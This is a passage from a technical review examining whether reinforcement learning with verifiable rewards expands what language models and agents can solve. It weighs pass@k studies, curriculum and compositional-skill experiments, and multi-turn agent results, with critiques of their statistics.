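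The experiment's weak point is its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its instructions list missing steps as an error, so it may reject a terse but valid solution from a base model and accept the fuller solutions that RL encourages. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found it fairly reliable. However, Yue and colleagues read their 7-billion-parameter base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems. Lucky guesses inflate the base model's score in mathematics, but they can't easily explain why the curves also cross on coding problems.

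*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a later study of models' internals, concludes that RLVR changes the final distribution of outputs but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. If that holds beyond arithmetic, the cleaner reasoning after RL may come from better selection among outputs the model could already produce.

### Longer and broader training

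Another objection is that the tested models were trained too little and on too few kinds of problem. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL expands the boundary, and suggests that earlier experiments stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but acknowledged a loss in pass@k. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) provides better evidence that RL expands the boundary. It reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting advantage on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, where correct answers are hard to guess.

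Training for more steps on a fixed set of maths problems doesn't seem to help by itself. In the Omni-MATH run, coverage kept falling through step 450. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Breadth is therefore the more plausible part of ProRL's argument, since neither run varied it.

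### New solutions behind a falling average

Chen, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless disagree with the sceptics' conclusion. Pass@256 can fall even when training teaches a model to solve new problems, for example if the model learns to solve ten and loses the ability to solve thirty others.

The proposed explanation for the losses is simple arithmetic. RLVR typically samples eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is at least 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on solutions the model already favours, and rarer solutions to other problems can disappear as a side effect. Only problems with no success in eight attempts leave room to expand the set of problems the model can solve, and standard GRPO learns nothing from those.

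Researchers tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. The researchers then trained only on problems with zero successes in eight attempts. The model could still learn from these because each failure earned a reward of −1 and the group average was not subtracted. This made the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifted probability to other answers. After this training, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks was higher than the base model's.

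Their full method, which gives most weight to such problems, produced these scores at k = 256:

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

On OlympiadBench it tied with the base model at 78.5%, and on Minerva it scored 81.1% against the base model's 80.9%. Only the AIME gain is large, and it amounts to three problems on a 30-problem exam. The experiment shows convincingly that much of the shrinkage is avoidable, but the evidence for expansion is weaker. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar distinction from a sceptical position. Most of the advantage of the protective method it tests comes from not losing problems that the base model could solve. The paper argues that solving problems the base model could not requires something extra, such as distillation, search,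 tools or a curriculum.

### What the model saw in pretraining

The conflicting results may come from different kinds of problem. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the pretraining data of a commercial or open-weight model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore trained their own small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial word problems. They set the exact number of arithmetic operations in each problem, and a program checked every step as well as the answer, so a lucky guess could not pass as a correct solution.

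Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of several difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the sceptics would predict. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The gains appeared both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's accuracy had been close to zero. RL didn't work when the training problems were much too hard.

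A second experiment varied how often a particular story setting appeared in the pretraining data, then gave every model the same RL. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Apparently RL needed the model to have some knowledge of the setting already, though very sparse knowledge was enough.

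This reconciles much of the evidence. Standard maths benchmarks resemble the 2-to-10 range, because pretraining already covers similar problems well. Factual recall is an extreme case, since a model can't work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made models much better at recalling facts in up to 64 attempts, but that their lead over the pre-RL models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Fine-tuning before RL also affects the results. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL on the same checkpoint lowered pass@32. The main limitation of the controlled experiment is its small scale. It used a 100-million-parameter model that knows only artificial word problems, which is very different from a model pretrained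 on the web.

### Choosing the problems, with help from a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep training near the limit of what five real models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could solve. In each of three rounds, they measured the difficulty of every training problem by sampling 256 attempts from the current model. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model for problems near that limit, then ran GRPO on a difficulty range that included hard problems but still gave the model enough successes to learn from.

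Averaged over the two AIME exams and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1, whose pass@256 on MATH500 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR but rose to 88.0% with the curriculum. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on AIME 2025 (36.7% against 33.3%) and on MATH500. Across all five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable with the curriculum, and the reported totals imply that only 38 went from solved to unsolved.

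That looks like the clear surplus of new solutions needed to claim expansion, but it isn't evidence for RL alone. The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the boundary. Cai and colleagues report only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full recipe, so the effects of the teacher, the choice of problems and the RL can't be separated.

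Some of the reported numbers also need explaining. The curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH500 with one attempt in the main results, but 46.1% in the appendix. The pass@256 scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. One of the "base" models, the same distilled reasoning model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition solutions, solves only 15.2% of MATH500 at the first attempt. A tight limit on response length or trouble with the answer format would explain such a low score, and part of the improvement could then come from learning to finish an answer properly.

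### What a limited number of attempts can prove

One correct solution with valid reasoning proves that a problem is within the base model's boundary, but repeated failures can't prove that it is outside. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 independent failures establish, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

Sceptics have the easier claim to prove. If the base model solves a problem, RL wasn't needed to make it solvable, but if the base model fails, it might still have succeeded with more attempts. Suppose a model solves some problem in 0.3% of attempts and training doesn't change that rate. The base model has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and if it does, the trained model still has a 54% chance of solving the problem in its own 256. An experimenter who tracks only the problems that the base model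 failed will therefore find new solutions even if training did nothing. To correct for this, the experimenter can also count the problems that only the base model solved, or sample the base model a second time.

The same limit applies to claims that training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve. If the trained model no longer solves a problem within 256 attempts (k = 256), its success rate may have fallen from 2% to 0.1%, and it might still solve the problem with a few thousand attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a model can reach and warns against equating the two. Pass@k scores also depend on the sampling temperature, the length limit and the answer format. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any marked position raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

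### Why agents could turn out differently

Yue and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLVR stay close to the base model because language allows so many possible outputs. Most outputs far from what the model usually writes are nonsense and earn no reward, so training reinforces what it already tends to do. In an agentic task, an error message or a search result can lead the model away from its usual outputs by giving it information it would not have produced itself. The base model also receives such feedback when it acts as an agent, so the question is whether RL changes how the model uses it.

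Repeated sampling is also a weaker substitute for reliability on long tasks, because every step has to go right in the same attempt, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a "multiplicative barrier" and argues that RLVR overcomes it by improving steps the model can already do. For a long enough task, the barrier would put the crossing point beyond any number of attempts a laboratory could run.

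Agents could also fare worse, because an agent that has lost its less common approaches may repeat a failed command where a more varied model would try something else. The first results are encouraging, however. *KARL* (2026) reports that RL on a search agent raised its scores along the whole curve.

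## Controlled experiments with synthetic skills: combining known steps into longer chains

Several groups have used invented tasks to test whether RL teaches a model to combine steps it already knows into longer chains than it could manage before. Like the artificial word problems of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, these tasks let researchers know what the model could do before RL.

### Chaining grade-school problems

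Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, used familiar questions but controlled how they fit together. They took short word problems from GSM8K and linked them so that each one needs the answer to the one before. One of their examples, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?
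3. James writes a letter to two friends twice a week, and each letter has as many pages as the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year?

Weng earns $10, so the wallet costs $100 and Betty needs another 100 − 50 − 15 − 30 = $5. James then writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages. If the model calculates Weng's pay as $11 instead, Betty needs $10 and James writes 2,080 pages. The reward depends only on the last number, so the model gets no credit for the steps it got right.

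The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO. It spent 200 training steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They compared this curriculum with training on single problems only, on five-problem chains only, and on a random mix of lengths. The table gives accuracy on chains built from GSM8K's test questions:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
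|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems, 200 steps | 83.2% | 39.4% | 18.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Single problems, compute equal to the curriculum's | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

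This is a small-scale example of benchmark divergence. The curriculum added about 3 points to the score on single problems and 23 points to the score on two-problem chains, yet the model trained on single problems would look better if only single-problem scores were compared. The random mix is an odd baseline. It used the same chain lengths as the curriculum but scored far below the untrained model on two-problem chains, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. The experiment therefore shows that practice on chains helped, but it is weaker evidence that the chains have to come in order of length.

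### Why single-problem accuracy does not predict the chain

If errors were independent, as in the simple p^H model, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains. The untrained model managed 35.1% and 20.1%. To describe the shortfall, Motwani and colleagues add a second factor:

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

Here s_j is the probability that everything is still correct after step j, and p is the accuracy on a single problem. The new term σ_j stands for whatever else the model needs at that depth, such as keeping track of earlier answers and using the right one in the right place. If σ_j is always 1, the formula reduces to p^H.

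Solving for σ with the paper's numbers shows that the improvement at the second step came mostly from σ. It rose from about 0.51 before training to 0.79 after the curriculum, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. At the fourth step, σ rose from 0.40 to 0.60. It hardly changed at the third step (0.69 to 0.72) or the fifth (0.64 to 0.61), so the data don't show σ declining smoothly with depth.

Some of the shortfall may also come from changed numbers rather than from chaining. The researchers measured p on the original GSM8K questions, but the later questions in a chain contain new numbers, and a model may do worse on a familiar question with unfamiliar numbers. Giving the model the altered questions one at a time, with the earlier answers filled in, would separate the two effects.

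### More attempts and other tests

Motwani and colleagues then gave each model up to 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, which are longer than any in training. As the number of attempts grew, the untrained model soon matched the model trained with RL on single problems, much as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. The curriculum-trained model stayed well ahead of both, even at 128 attempts. This is capability expansion by the practical definition. But the untrained model can already solve each kind of step most of the time when given that step alone, so the new ability is completing many steps correctly in one attempt.

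The training also helped on unchained problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on single GSM8K problems. The paper correctly describes this as a doubling, but on a 30-problem exam it is an increase from about 1.5 solved problems to about 3.2. On the 2025 exam, accuracy went from 1.8% to 3.0%. The MATH-500 score rose by five points, and accuracy on a set of propositional logic puzzles improved from 22.9% to 47.1%, while accuracy on geometry puzzles fell slightly. So some of what the model had learned did show up on short benchmarks, but much less clearly than on the chains.

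### Why short chains make long ones learnable

The paper also proves a result about how much data the two approaches need. When the reward comes only at the end, an attempt that fails along the way provides little information, so the ratio of training signal to noise grows with the number of attempts times the success rate.

If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step chain about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step chain about once in a million. Training directly on the full chain therefore needs a batch of attempts that grows exponentially with length. With a curriculum, the model masters the steps one at a time, in order, so it usually reaches the step it is currently learning. To finish with 50% success on the whole chain, it has to get each step right about 93% of the time for ten steps and 97% for twenty. Near the end of each stage, failures are the rare,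 informative attempts, and the batch needed grows roughly in proportion to one over the step's failure rate. That is about 15 for ten steps and 29 for twenty, up to a constant factor. Doubling the length from ten to twenty steps therefore roughly doubles the batch, compared with a thousandfold increase when training directly on the full chain. Rewarding every correct step separately would give the same scaling as the curriculum, but it requires checking every step.

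The proof assumes that each depth has its own parameters, which shorter chains can't train, and that the model doesn't forget earlier stages. The first assumption looks a little too strict. After training on chains of up to three problems, accuracy on four-problem chains rose from 6.7% to 15.6%, slightly above the roughly 13% predicted if σ at step four stays fixed. A bigger concern for real tasks is that the theorem assumes shorter versions are available. A chain of five word problems is easy to cut to two, but it is less obvious what the first fifth of a software migration is, or how to check it.

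### Composing invented functions

GSM8K questions are public, so the base model may have seen many of them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented new skills instead. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, and another appends the reversed string to the original. Applying them to "bee" in that order gives "be" and then "beeb", while the opposite order gives "beeeeb" and then "beb". A model therefore has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

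The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model saw the definitions, wrote worked answers, and then trained on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function name meant. In the second stage, it never saw a definition. It trained with RL on compositions of some of the functions and was tested on compositions of the others.

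After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of two-function problems and almost none of the longer ones. RL on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on either length. Imitation didn't have this effect. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the same starting model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems, its accuracy reached only 15% on new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems.

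On one- and two-function problems, the starting model caught up with the RL-trained model as the number of attempts grew, but on five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that the sceptics' result comes partly from testing on problems that the base model can already solve, where RL can add little.

The types of error also changed. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, often working out one function as if the others weren't there. After RL on two-function problems, this error disappeared, and the most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong.

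The imitation result is evidence against the possibility that RL only restored a skill the first stage had suppressed. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested function calls, but the first stage then trained the model on about 116,000 solutions that each dealt with a single function, so it may have learned to stop after one. If that were the only problem, fine-tuning on correct two-function solutions should have been enough to fix it.

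The gain also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). A model that knew the puzzle's basic arithmetic solved 17% of three-number problems. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included string compositions raised it to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had no basic Countdown training failed completely.

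### Which parts the model has to know first

That last failure suggests that RL can combine skills but can't supply missing ones. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with invented people. The model memorized biographies containing some facts about them, while other facts appeared only in the prompt. For example, to name the occupation of a newspaper's new chief editor's business partner, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and then recall who her partner is.

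The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B either two separate skills (remembering facts and reading them from the prompt) or the combined task directly. Training on the combined task directly gave 90% accuracy on familiar question types but only 18% on questions with a relation missing from the training questions. The model that learned the skills separately started at 35% on familiar types. RL on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled its accuracy at every level of novelty.

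When the model had learned only one of the two skills, the same RL failed to produce broad generalisation. RL also barely helped models that had been fine-tuned on a small share of the combined questions, even though they started with similar scores. The benefit of RL therefore depended on whether the model had both skills, and the starting score didn't predict it.

Pass@k showed the same split. The model with both skills still did better after RL than before it at 512 attempts, while for the model trained directly on combined questions, the version before RL had caught up by 32. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the mechanism was "functionally absent" before RL, but 512 failed attempts can't establish that. Their error analysis is more persuasive. Before RL, wrong answers typically broke down about a fifth of the way through the chain, mostly at a fact in the prompt. After RL, they broke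 down about 70% of the way through, mostly at a fact the model had to remember.

### Practising the parts or the whole

However, training separate skills with RL does not guarantee that a model can combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but that models usually still failed when a problem needed two of them together.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison. It uses operations on data structures, the standard ways programs store information. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives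 [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model is graded only on the final list.

One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps and with problems of length 5 to 10. The tests went up to length 30. The results depended on how the operations fitted together:

- When the task repeated one operation, single-operation training helped slightly on sequences, and sequence training helped on both.
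- When insertions and deletions alternated unpredictably, single-operation training gave little or no gain on sequences. Sequence training gave a clear gain, and was about as good as single-operation training on single operations.
- When the task split into branches whose results had to be merged later, the model trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero as problems grew. The model trained on whole tasks did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply.

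He and colleagues explain this with a bound: the probability of failing a compound task is at most C times the error rate on single operations. C is larger when situations that arise midway through a long task are rarer in the single-operation training, and it is always at least the number of steps. If the error rate is 1%, the task has twenty steps and training covers those situations perfectly, the model fails at most 20% of the time. If C is 100 because some situations hardly ever occur in training, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier because every sequence starts with a single operation, so a model that does well on sequences must usually get that first one right.

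*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect with larger models and problems made by combining existing ones. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 40% accuracy on three-part problems after RL on the original problems, and 69% after RL that included two-part problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 78%. The paper suggests that combined problems help by making the model recombine skills and by indirectly checking its intermediate work, since a wrong first answer usually makes the second wrong too.

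One result in *Select and Improve* (2026) appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues. RL on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without these, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-function problems, which their model could already solve sometimes. A model that has never chained anything may fail every attempt at a three-part problem, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce.

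If so, the experiments agree fairly well. RL with a reward for the final answer can teach a model to carry out longer chains than it trained on, as long as it already knows the steps, the training tasks require combining them, and the shortest of those tasks are easy enough that it occasionally succeeds.

### Structure as well as length

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguish two kinds of new problem: longer ones, and ones of the same length that need a new arrangement of known steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and 40% to 45% of six-number ones.

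To test whether a model could learn new arrangements of steps, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle of the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, from the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these forms. Before RL it could write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even over many samples, because it couldn't tell when to use them. The researchers don't claim that this settles the dispute about new abilities, and they consider pass@k too coarse to show what a model has learned.

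Some arrangements stayed difficult. One way to make 24 from 8, 3, 8 and 3 is 8/(3 − 8/3), but the model has to write "8 divided by" before it has written the divisor that makes this work. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's four-number expressions were correct 61% of the time when they divided one number by a group of three, 77% when the group of three came first, and 88% when they had two groups of two. A comparison model trained by imitation learned the forms in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come from RL rather than the puzzle itself. Tasks with the same number of steps can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, and those that require planning ahead benefit least from RL.

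### The distance from these tasks to an agent's work

Most of these models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and even the 30-billion-parameter model is small compared with current frontier systems. A larger model may already combine steps well after pretraining, which would leave RL less to add. But it also has far more skills that RL could combine.

In most of the experiments, the prompt also contains the plan. The word problems are given in order, the nested functions show which to apply first, and the list operations are written as instructions. An agent repairing a program has to work out the steps for itself. Countdown is the closest to this, and looking ahead caused trouble there. Real tasks may also require steps the model doesn't know. When He and colleagues tested their sequence-trained models on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions,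 performance improved only modestly.

No environment responds to the model in these tasks either. The model has to keep every intermediate result in its own text, whereas an agent can often look up the current state of a file or database, so the tracking problem behind σ could be less serious for agents. But none of this training gives a model practice in reacting to errors and surprises. In a small tool-use pilot, He and colleagues again found that training on single calls transferred poorly to requests that needed several. These calls ran in parallel, though, so the model didn't have to read the result of one before choosing the next.

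## Controlled experiments on agents that act over many turns

Two studies from 2026 compare small models before and after RL in environments that, unlike the synthetic tasks, respond to what the model does. Both conclude that the trained agents solve tasks the base models can't. Zhai and colleagues base this conclusion on only a handful of search questions, so their result could be due to chance. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, has broader evidence and attributes much of the gain to better recovery from errors.

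### Attempts and turns

Zhai and colleagues introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T turns. The usual pass@k formula estimates this probability from attempts limited to T turns. When T = 0, the agent has to answer without tools, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k.

Suppose an agent is asked "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" and has a search tool that returns one paragraph per turn. The first search finds the paragraph about the film, which names the director, and the second search has to use that name. With T = 1, the attempt ends as soon as the agent learns the name, and the next attempt starts without it. An agent with 64 such attempts can look up the director 64 times and still not know the nationality, while a single attempt with T = 2 may be enough. The agent can get around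 this limit only by guessing, remembering the director from pretraining, or finding a paragraph that happens to contain the answer.

### A search agent before and after training

Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool for answering questions from HotPotQA, each of which needs two paragraphs of evidence. For each question, the tool searched only ten paragraphs, the two relevant ones and eight irrelevant ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO on 200 questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and up to five searches per attempt. They trained another copy with SFT on one demonstration for each of the same questions.

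The tests had three parts with 100 problems each. The maths problems allowed no tool. In the comparison questions, the agent can plan both searches from the question itself. The two-search questions work like the one about the film director. Each model got 64 attempts at every problem, with up to five searches on the last two parts:

| Test | Solved by base | Solved by SFT | Solved by RL | Solved by RL but not base | Solved by base but not RL |
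|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-search questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the two-search questions, the base model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%). The two models were level at about four attempts, and with 64 the RL model led by four points. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse on single-answer problems, where the RL model did better with few attempts and the base model caught up with more. Zhai and colleagues therefore conclude that RL expanded the range of problems the agent could solve on tasks where each search depends on the last.

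### Could it be chance?

The base and RL models had different results on only six two-search questions, five favoring the RL model and one favoring the base model. If training had changed nothing, each of the six would be equally likely to favor either model. A split of 5 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, would then occur 14 times out of 64 (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.22), so the gain could be due to chance.

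Zhai and colleagues use a bootstrap, redrawing the 64 attempts many times from the observed success rates, and note that the number of newly solved questions stays above zero. But this count can't be negative, and two runs of an unchanged model would also differ on a few problems. Even in the maths test, where RL changed nothing overall, the interval for newly solved problems is 1 to 6. On the two-search questions, the interval for gains (2 to 8) overlaps the one for losses (1 to 5).

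Other results in the paper suggest that differences of this size are common. The same RL run solved 78 two-search questions at training step 850 and 81 at step 1,000. A variant with a bonus for unusual searches, which stopped early, also solved 78, gaining four and losing three. Even SFT on search questions gained five maths problems and lost none.

Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten questions gained and two lost (p of about 0.04). That result is more encouraging, but pooling is a choice made after seeing the data, and it undercuts the claim that the expansion is specific to dependent searches. Each kind had five questions gained and one lost, although the paper calls one expansion small and the other substantial.

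The results with fewer turns also weaken that claim. With only one search allowed, the base model solved 67 of the two-search questions within 64 attempts, so most of them didn't strictly need a second search. The RL model solved 71. Its lead of four questions was the same with five searches allowed, which is hard to explain if RL had mainly taught it to connect searches. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that work with images. When these agents called a tool, a comparison model without tools usually answered the same question correctly.

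The advantage of RL over SFT is better supported. The RL model solved nine two-search questions that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved (p ≈ 0.02). Since both models trained on the same questions, Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's own exploration. However, they built the SFT demonstrations by filling a fixed template with the dataset's annotations. SFT took about 12 minutes, whereas RL took 55 hours and used 16,000 attempts. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts, as Yuan and colleagues did with invented functions. The SFT model solved three questions that the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved, but this decline could also be chance (p ≈ 0.34).

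### Is reweighting a new ability?

To find out what the training changed, Zhai and colleagues then measured the base model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts text) on 200 successful RL trajectories. It was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning, so they conclude that RL mainly changed how the agent interprets what it finds. But queries mostly reuse words from the question, so they are probably easier for any model to predict than free text. The paper doesn't report the base model's perplexity on its own trajectories, which would show how much of the gap comes from RL.

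The RL model's searches stayed varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the base model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of searches, the RL model 45.5 and the SFT model only 14.7. The crossing curves might instead simply reflect these differences in variety, because more varied output can lower the success rate of a single attempt while raising the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds, as a higher sampling temperature can. The experiment used only one temperature, 0.7.

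In another test, one model received the searches and results from the other's successful attempts and had to answer from them. The four combinations gave 10 or 11 correct answers out of 77 and 12 out of 81, too close to say whether searching or reasoning had improved. The most useful evidence comes from the five newly solved questions. In each, the base model found the right paragraph with its first search, but then repeated the question, wrote too narrow a query or picked out the wrong name. The RL model copied the right name into its next search.

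The paper's summary is that RL reweighted strategies the base model already had. This contradicts the claim that RL expanded the boundary under the paper's strict definition, which allows unlimited attempts.

The two claims can both be true when each model gets 64 attempts. Suppose the right strategy succeeds in 0.5% of the base model's attempts and RL raises this to 5%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts then rises from 27% to 96%. An experimenter would usually count the question as newly solved, even though the model has learned no new strategy. The higher success rate is an improvement for someone who runs the agent once or twice, but it gives no reason to expect success on tasks where the base model's strategies never work.

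### Four more environments

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in four environments. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. BFCL requires sequences of tool calls, InterCode-SQL requires database queries, and FrozenLake requires finding a path across a grid. In all four, the models trained with GRPO continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew to 128. The result also held for two other RL algorithms, for models from two other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks.

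This consistency makes chance a much less likely explanation here than for the six search questions. However, the paper doesn't list which problems each model gained and lost, and its sampling settings may underestimate the base models. At each step, the settings exclude the least likely tokens, which together make up about 10% of the probability. A base model can never produce a solution that depends on one of those tokens, however many attempts it gets. RL might only need to make such a token slightly more likely for the solution to appear.

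The advantage also depended on the number of turns. This table gives the chance of success within eight attempts for the 4-billion-parameter model, before and after GRPO:

| Environment (full limit) | A quarter of the turns | Half of the turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 30.3% → 28.7% | 49.1% → 55.1% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 34.0% → 29.2% | 43.5% → 48.0% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
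| BFCL (24 turns) | 3.0% → 2.5% | 15.6% → 17.6% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 23.1% → 23.1% | 28.8% → 32.2% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible with so few turns, but both models scored well below the highest achievable score that Zhu and colleagues calculated. Each turn in DeepCoder-MT is a complete program, so an agent could in principle solve any problem on its first turn. RL lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's DeepCoder-MT score from 42.8% to 31.5% when it had a quarter of the turns and raised it from 56.8% to 66.5% when it had all of them.

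With the same model and programming problems, RL appears to hurt performance when the agent gets two or three submissions and to help when it gets ten. A coding benchmark that accepts one answer per problem would probably miss the improvement, so this result is close to the gap between short benchmarks and long tasks that this report examines.

RL doesn't have to cause the loss at low limits. In ordinary training, an agent gets the same reward whether it succeeds on the second turn or the tenth, so the reward does little to encourage a correct first program. Zhu and colleagues also tried varying the turn limit during training and telling the model how many turns it had left. On DeepCoder-MT, the 4-billion-parameter model then scored 38.1% with a quarter of the turns, above the base model, and 61.2% with all of them.

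### Worse single actions, better recovery

To find out where the gain came from, Zhu and colleagues put the base and RL versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations, half taken from the base model's trajectories and half from the RL model's. They sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared their average quality. They measured quality in FrozenLake by the exact value of each move, which they could calculate, and in DeepCoder-MT by the share of tests that the next program passed.

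The RL model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones. On average, its actions were no better than the base model's, and perhaps slightly worse. During the DeepCoder-MT training, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The scoring may slightly underrate the RL model, since a program that passes few tests can still reveal what is wrong. But there is no sign that RL made every step more reliable.

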